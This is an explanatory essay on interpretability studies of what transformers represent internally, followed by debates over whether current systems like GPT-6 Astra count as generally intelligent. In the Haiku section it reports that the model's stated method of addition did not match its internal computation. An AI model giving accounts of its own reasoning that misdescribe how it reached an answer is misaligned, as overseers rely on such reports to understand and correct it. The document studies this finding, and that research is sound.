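In the coin example, an ideal forecaster needs to track one number, the probability that the coin has two heads. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such probabilities inside small transformers. Their first process jumps between three hidden states and produces the symbols A, B and C. The forecaster's belief is now three probabilities, one for each hidden state. They add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. After each new symbol, the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update the point's position. For this process, the points that an ideal forecaster can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

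Shai and colleagues tested this unusually specific prediction by using linear regression to look for a flat surface within the network's 64 activations on which the recordings would form the same fractal. They found one. The pattern still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing between inputs and beliefs, the pattern collapsed to a point in the middle, so the regression had not simply forced the data into the expected shape.

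A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the forecast for the second is the same, but the first bit is still needed to predict the third. The network represented such cases differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between ideal beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in the next-token forecast much less well (0.31). Training to predict the next token had therefore led the network to represent information about later tokens too.

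These experiments used probing without intervention, so they show that the beliefs are present but don't establish that the predictions depend on them.

### Austin, a rabbit and a sum

Real language models are harder to study because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute network whose 30 million units, called features, approximately reproduce Haiku's activations. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the team traced which features influenced which others, then tested their explanation by changing activations in Haiku itself.

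When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". According to the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced that answer. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route through Texas.

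Haiku also completed a rhyming couplet about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Haiku was still producing one token at a time, but its choice of early words depended on a word it had not yet reached.

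Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain sums by imitating explanations in their training data, and learn to do sums through a separate process. In this case Haiku answered before explaining, but they also report cases where written reasoning doesn't match the internal computation.

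The features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active in text that contains no sums. One example was an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which Haiku predicted the year 1995. That is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the team substituted features for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. Haiku was therefore reusing part of its addition machinery to predict the year in a citation.

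These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even in those cases it captures only a small part of the mechanism. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how much of its behaviour those mechanisms explain.

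### Arithmetic by narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a more fragmented kind of arithmetic in four open models, the largest being Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. To find which components mattered, they gave a model "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activations with those from "21 + 17 =". They counted the component as important if this made the answer 158 less likely and 38 more likely.

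In the smaller version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the arithmetic performance. One of them activated on subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. Suppose a second neuron does the same for results ending in 8, and a third for results between 140 and 160. Only 158 would get a higher probability from all three. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most influential neurons as following simple rules of this kind. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

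The boundary between heuristics and an algorithm is not always clear. Haiku's two routes would together be a valid method of addition if one always estimated the sum to within four and the other always got the last digit right. The important difference is that schoolbook addition works for numbers of any length, while neurons tuned to particular ranges below 1,000 have no obvious way to handle larger numbers. Rules like these could explain why GPT-4 did so much better in base 10 than in base 9, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't published the model's weights.

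### A taxi driver with a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. A transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, and almost every turn it predicted was legal.

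Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can get such scores even if it represents the underlying world poorly. In one hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward journeys are legal after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 10% on a test of whether its predictions followed this rule, and a network trained on random drives scored 50%. The street map the team reconstructed from the random-drive network's journeys contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the team forced random detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid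 journeys from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%.

Actual language models did badly on a similar test. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how to seat three people, and it solved all of them. But it scored only 21% when they checked whether it accepted the same further statements after equivalent sets of clues.

The taxi tests measured only outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the inside of the random-drive network and found an accurate map. They could read the current intersection from the network's activations. In 200 test scenes, they changed this encoded position to another intersection, from which a different turn led to the destination. The network output that turn 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the change and 8% when they used random intersections. They also found a "goal compass", a representation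 of the destination's direction. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's failures to losing track of its position. The network represents about 4,500 intersections with 1,600 activations per layer, so the representations overlap. Late in a long journey, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and signals for other intersections interfere. Such journeys were rare in training, where the destination was typically 9 moves away, but common in the reconstruction test, where the median was 32. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of journeys without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%, so many detours still failed.

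Networks trained on more direct routes are a different matter. The table combines the results of both studies.

| Training journeys | Score on equivalent routes | Valid journeys with detours at half of turns | Intersections that a probe reads with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 5% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random drives | 50% | 97% | 99.6% |

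Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right for the first two networks but wrong for the third. The third network had a good internal map but made errors when using it, and those errors made the reconstructed map strange.

### Good orbits, bad gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by the force of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them. The network, a transformer with 109 million weights, was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

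The researchers then trained the network a little further, on examples of the gravitational force on each planet, and examined its guesses for the rest. A learner with few examples has to rely on assumptions, so its guesses reveal those assumptions. This idea is related to the no-free-lunch theorems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*², where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of the network's guesses. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple learner that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

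Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. The models mostly predicted the other forces poorly. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the experiment partly tested whether a model would recognise a gravitational problem without being told.

The orbit network failed partly because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that such a network starts with no information that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501, and they found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space. They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to make the models less sensitive to their own errors.

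The networks represented the orbit differently depending on how many earlier positions they received. With 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately over long periods, so its training did not favor representing forces.

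Their setting was easier than the original because the sun always had the same mass, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on position. They also used probes without testing whether the networks relied on what the probes found. The original failure may be better read as showing that a network can predict orbits well without Newton's law, as Kepler did. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found that extra training on a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along its orbit, improved a token-based network's long forecasts. Ordinary prediction training had not given that network enough of the physical structure that was useful to it.

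### When does training produce a map?

The taxi and Othello results suggest that varied training data helps. A network that sees only shortest routes rarely has to recover from an odd turn, so it can do well without tracking its position precisely. Similarly, in Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games was coherent, while one trained on championship games failed as soon as it was forced into unusual moves.

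The amount of training data could be part of the explanation, because there were 91 million random drives and only 2.9 million shortest routes, and far more random Othello games than championship ones. But the taxi network trained on 31 million journeys in varied traffic did no better on equivalent routes than the one trained on 2.9 million, so more of the same kind of data was apparently not enough.

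Even networks with good maps tend to group situations by what can happen next. In the 2025 study, a network that had to draw Othello boards often got discs wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues treat this as evidence of a shortcut. The taxi network has similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues regard this as useful because confusing two such intersections usually does no immediate harm. The network grouped intersections this way early in training and learned to tell individual ones apart later. A shortcut can therefore be a stage in building a map and remain useful afterwards.

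These studies don't settle how the largest current models work. The taxi, Othello and orbit networks each learned a single subject, and the largest had 1.5 billion weights. The studies of general-purpose models cover short sums in Llama 3 and selected prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is two years older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's notes on the ARC games record objects, rules and plans, but the notes are part of its output and may not describe the computation behind them, just as Haiku's account of its own addition did not match how it added. A single verdict is also unlikely to fit a whole model, since Haiku used both a two-step inference and a shortcut to get from Dallas to Austin.

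## Do current systems meet human-level standards of general intelligence?

One can compare a model's results with people's without knowing how the model produces them. Most definitions of AGI require such a comparison, but they differ on which people and tasks to use.

### Passing for human

In the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. Judges identified the actual humans as human much less often, according to an article by Johnson for the university.

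If the judge has to decide which of two participants is the human and which is the machine, a perfect imitation would be picked as the human half the time, because the judge would be guessing. A machine that is picked more often fits the judge's idea of a person better than real people do. It could do this by being chatty, vague and bad at arithmetic, so a high score is better evidence of acting skill than of general ability. Which abilities are tested also depends on what the judge thinks to ask.

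Turing may not have meant the imitation game as a test of general intelligence. In a discussion of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Turing's paper asks whether machines can think, and that the word "intelligence" occurs only once after the title.

### Outperforming people at work

The standard in OpenAI's charter is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴绛枫, 2026) points out that this standard doesn't require consciousness, emotions or a humanlike way of thinking.

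Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam to test predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. It has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing. In July 2026, agents completed only about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. The College Fix quotes the researchers as saying that every agent they tested, including Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on the exam but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴绛枫 considers closer to real office work.

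AI systems can complete a task without outperforming a person at it. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) describes an MIT experiment in which most of the AI's work was only "minimally sufficient". Reliability is another weakness. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (虎嗅网, 2026), Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes at 80%. The article also describes an AI system that ran a small San Francisco shop by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without scrutiny, and lost $62,000 in four months.

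These results suggest that current systems don't yet meet OpenAI's standard, but the charter doesn't specify how to count "most" work. Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners who each earn $30,000 a year and 40 programmers who each earn $100,000. A machine that outperforms every programmer but can't clean would meet the standard if work is measured by wages, because programmers earn 69% of the total ($4.0 million out of $5.8 million). It wouldn't meet the standard if work is measured by the number of workers, because programmers make up only 40% of them.

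### DeepMind's levels

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that separate the breadth of a system's abilities from how well it performs. A general system is "emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, and "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult. It is "expert" at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A system can therefore count as general but weak, which a single threshold doesn't allow.

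Systems with very uneven abilities are harder to assign a level. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, which puts them above nearly everyone. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published three months earlier, gives the best model's accuracy at reading analogue clocks as 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. A model with both results wouldn't even be competent if it had to reach the level on every task, but it could be an expert if most tasks were enough, depending on its other results.

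### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper turns this definition into a score using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading psychological model of how human abilities are organised. The theory places the general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

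Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points, and divided the points among narrower skills. In reading and writing, for example, GPT-4 scored 0 out of 1 for recognising letters within words, 2 out of 3 for comprehension, 3 out of 3 for composition and 1 out of 3 for correct usage, for a total of 6 out of 10.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
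| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

(Some accounts give GPT-5 58%, but the domain scores in the table add up to 57, the figure on the project's website.)

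The zeros for storing memories come from questions such as what was on the user's grocery list, or what the user and the model discussed yesterday. Developers partly work around this weakness by giving a model a very long input or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can create an illusion of generality, because they are expensive and would break down on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience.

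As of August 2026, the website listed no scores for newer models, so 57% is not a measure of current systems. Astra and Fable 5.2 would probably do much better at reasoning and vision, but memory may have improved less. In July, Mantell and Stewart introduced EBR-bench, a test built around a complex board game, and found that AI struggles to learn from experience. 虎嗅网 also observes that Astra discards the notation it invents for each ARC game, so it can't build on that notation in the next game.

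A score of 100% is a higher standard than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered everything on the tests, not just anyone with a college degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus and would lose points. Researchers would have to give the same tests to typical educated adults to measure how far a model is from their level.

Unlike OpenAI, Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and reject economic value as a criterion, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. They use the term "replacement AI" for systems that do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. By these definitions, AGI could arrive well before the systems OpenAI's charter describes, or after them if most paid work turned out not to need long-term memory.

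### What an average hides

A system that scores 80 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth has the same average, 72, as a system that scores 72 in all ten. If the missing ability is memory, the first system would be highly capable in other areas but unable to remember what it had learned.

A person's average score is a fair guide to each ability because human abilities are correlated. Someone who excels at mathematics, for example, can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation. GPT-5, by contrast, scores 10 in mathematics and 0 in memory storage, a combination that human tests weren't designed to summarise.

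Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises such gaps. If the *n* abilities have scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>n</sub>*, their generalised mean is

*M<sub>p</sub>* = ( (1/*n*) Σ *s<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>* )<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

When *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores count for more. At *p* = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. The system with nine 80s and a 0 then scores 0, while the one with ten 72s still scores 72. Fourati's measure is the average of *M<sub>p</sub>* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

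| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% even though it scored 0 in memory storage, because Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001 to keep the formula working. This choice largely determines the result. If the replacement were 0.01, or 1% of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its overall score would be about 36% instead of 24%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish 1% from a ten-thousandth of 1%, so the 24% figure shouldn't be taken literally.

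Fourati's more useful result is that raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30% would raise its average by only 3 points, from 58% to 61%, but would raise its geometric mean from 16% to 55%. The same gain in vision or speed would raise the average just as much, but a developer who wanted a higher geometric mean would have to start with memory.

Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and GPT-5's successors have since scored above 95% on ARC-AGI-2. The better argument for the stricter measure is that some abilities are necessary for others. For example, a system that forgets its instructions can't complete a month-long project, however well it reasons.

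### The argument that AGI is already here

In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. The four authors, who work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, start from a common informal definition, under which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that no sharp line separates such systems from others, though people can still recognise clear cases, such as a human on one side and a pocket calculator on the other.

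They then remove requirements that individual humans don't meet, such as mastery of every field or superhuman ability. General intelligence doesn't have to be perfect either, since even experts make mistakes, and it doesn't need a humanlike brain. They still require breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas.

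For evidence, Chen and colleagues rely on behaviour. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding. People infer it from conversation and solved problems, and become more confident as examples accumulate. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence about models into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
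- The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that leading models have reached the expert tier. They don't require the superhuman tier, because hardly any humans reach it. As Chen puts it in Johnson's article, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

The table shows their answers to some common objections, with replies that readers posted on Daily Nous.

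| Objection | Answer by Chen and colleagues | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no bodies | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Some of the cognitive tasks that humans can do involve movement |
| Models act only when asked | So did the Oracle of Delphi, if one thinks of it as a system that answers questions correctly | *General* intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
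| Models state falsehoods confidently | People have false memories and biases | A professor can usually tell which of their own answers are shaky |
| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year | Such a large difference suggests a different kind of learning |
| Models have no world model | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if things were different | A system could make such predictions without understanding anything |

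Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it "anthropocentric bias" when critics include what humans do with their bodies. Chen and colleagues could avoid this inconsistency by limiting their definition to tasks a person can do at a keyboard, but this would narrow their conclusion.

The chess example is convincing if intelligence means what a system can do now, but it fails under Chollet's definition, which would rate the player who learned in a year as more intelligent. The answer about world models relies only on outputs, although studies of the networks themselves now provide better evidence that some models represent how a situation is arranged.

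Chen and colleagues also set aside LeCun's view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, because they consider it too far removed from most discussion of AI. This is reasonable for their purpose, since anyone who holds that view will reject their conclusion whatever models do.

### Does it matter where the behaviour comes from?

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects in the Daily Nous discussion that behaviour can't define intelligence. In principle, an enormous table could list a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies there would behave like a person, but only the people who compiled the table would be intelligent.

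The example refutes the claim that the right behaviour is intelligence by definition. It is weaker against the claim that intelligence is the best explanation of a model's behaviour, because nobody could build the table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> messages of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a real model must be doing something other than looking up whole replies. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, since the table shows that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the behaviour. He takes language models to be much smaller systems of that kind, but this assumes that they aren't intelligent, which is the point in dispute.

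His point about evidence is stronger. Engineers built language models to produce text like people's, so humanlike text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. That doesn't necessarily make the evidence worthless, and researchers can test models further with problems that no human text answers.

In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat humans and language models as equally mysterious. Vannacci reasons that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its answers, so intelligence is the only explanation available. Language models, however, are built systems that work by a known principle, "statistical optimization of token prediction", which Vannacci thinks is enough to explain what they do. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

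Whether Vannacci's test works depends on what "mechanism" means. If it means training on prediction, it leaves too much unexplained, such as why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" when researchers replaced its Texas features with California ones. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says that nobody has a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. If "mechanism" means every calculation in the network, it does explain every output, but then no computer program could ever pass the test, even though Vannacci says that AGI may be possible in principle. Humans would also fail the test if scientists one day traced every human answer to the activity of neurons, yet few people would conclude that humans had never been intelligent.

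Other critics would reject the inference whatever researchers found. Several readers on Daily Nous mention John Searle, known for the Chinese room thought experiment. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, so well that people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. A model's success at a task can't refute this objection, because the objection doesn't imply that the model would fail.

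### Human tests for a nonhuman mind

In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through nonhuman mechanisms. She sees this as a reason to doubt that tests made for humans measure the same thing in machines. Chen and colleagues also think of models as alien, but they conclude that people shouldn't judge them by human peculiarities.

An exam for people tests a small sample of the abilities the examiner cares about, on the assumption that someone who has those abilities usually has the others too. Someone who can win an olympiad medal can also read a clock, so an olympiad doesn't need to test clock reading. The Stanford figures show that this assumption can fail for a model. An employer who chooses a model based on its exam results would therefore have to test many abilities that nobody would think of testing in a person. The methods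 Mitchell wants to borrow from research on babies and animals suit this problem, because psychologists in that field can't take humanlike abilities for granted either.

This weakens the *Nature* article's expert-tier evidence more than its conversation-tier evidence, because a conversation can cover any topic, while an olympiad medal is evidence only of mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues answer this partly by citing results from many fields. The more varied the tests, the less the argument depends on assumptions about untested abilities.

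### GPT-6 Astra against the proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society compared the system's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed. It stated that no empirical test is generally accepted. The proposals include Turing's imitation game, IQ-style tests, the coffee test (enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee), the robot student test (earn a university degree) and Nils Nilsson's employment test (do the jobs that people do). Others involve Atari games, driving, robotics and independent scientific research.

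Astra had taken only some of these tests. For Turing's game, the comparison included only results from earlier GPT models. Astra's scores in other areas included 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems; 72.6% on a test of operating a computer; and its results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The evidence therefore supports Brockman's view more strongly in mathematics and unfamiliar games than in physical tasks, for which a language model would need a robot.

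The Lovelace test, one of the older proposals, requires a machine to create something its designers can't account for from its design. This is close to Vannacci's requirement and has the same ambiguity. OpenAI's engineers couldn't explain step by step why Astra invented a particular notation for an ARC game, but they could in principle trace every calculation that led to it.

AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra translated it into a form a computer could check. The discovery is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but only the translation is evidence about Astra.

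### Ten tasks and a bet

The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters.
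2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
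9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Developers can't use ten completely separate systems, but they may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

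According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He was nevertheless impressed that Astra built explicit symbolic models of the ARC games, an approach he had advocated for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability would be in open-ended, real-world tasks.

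Astra's results bear on at least two of the tasks. It learned the ARC games without instructions, but these are small puzzles on a grid, and task 4 covers almost any video game. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is one example of task 10, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The judges will have to decide how much these partial successes count. They will also have to use their own taste, since no measurement can determine whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

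The bet sets a much higher standard than the *Nature* article. By Marcus and Brundage's account, ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two require expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the most accomplished humans can do. A system that succeeded at all of the first six would still need two of tasks 7 to 10 to reach eight points. Almost no human could do that, so a system could fail the bet and still be as generally intelligent as a person.

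### Facts and definitions

虎嗅网 argues that the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived shows that it hasn't, because the dispute would end if a system had crossed the threshold. This doesn't follow, because people who agree on every test result can still disagree about AGI if they define it differently.

| Question | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|
| Can AI do most paid work better than people? | Facts, once someone specifies how to count "most" |
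| Can a model keep and use what it learned weeks ago? | Facts |
| Do Astra's abilities in games carry over to open-ended work? | Facts |
| Can strength in mathematics make up for a lack of memory? | The definition, though how much work depends on memory is a fact |
| Must a general intelligence set its own goals, have a body or learn from little data? | The definition |
| Can a system with a known mechanism be intelligent? | The definition, and the philosophy of mind |

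Chen and colleagues disagree with Marcus in large part because they set different standards for general intelligence. They don't deny that current models lack independent goals, and Marcus doesn't deny that Astra is a real advance. The two sides may also disagree on the factual question of how often a model that excels on tests will fail at ordinary work that nobody has turned into a test.
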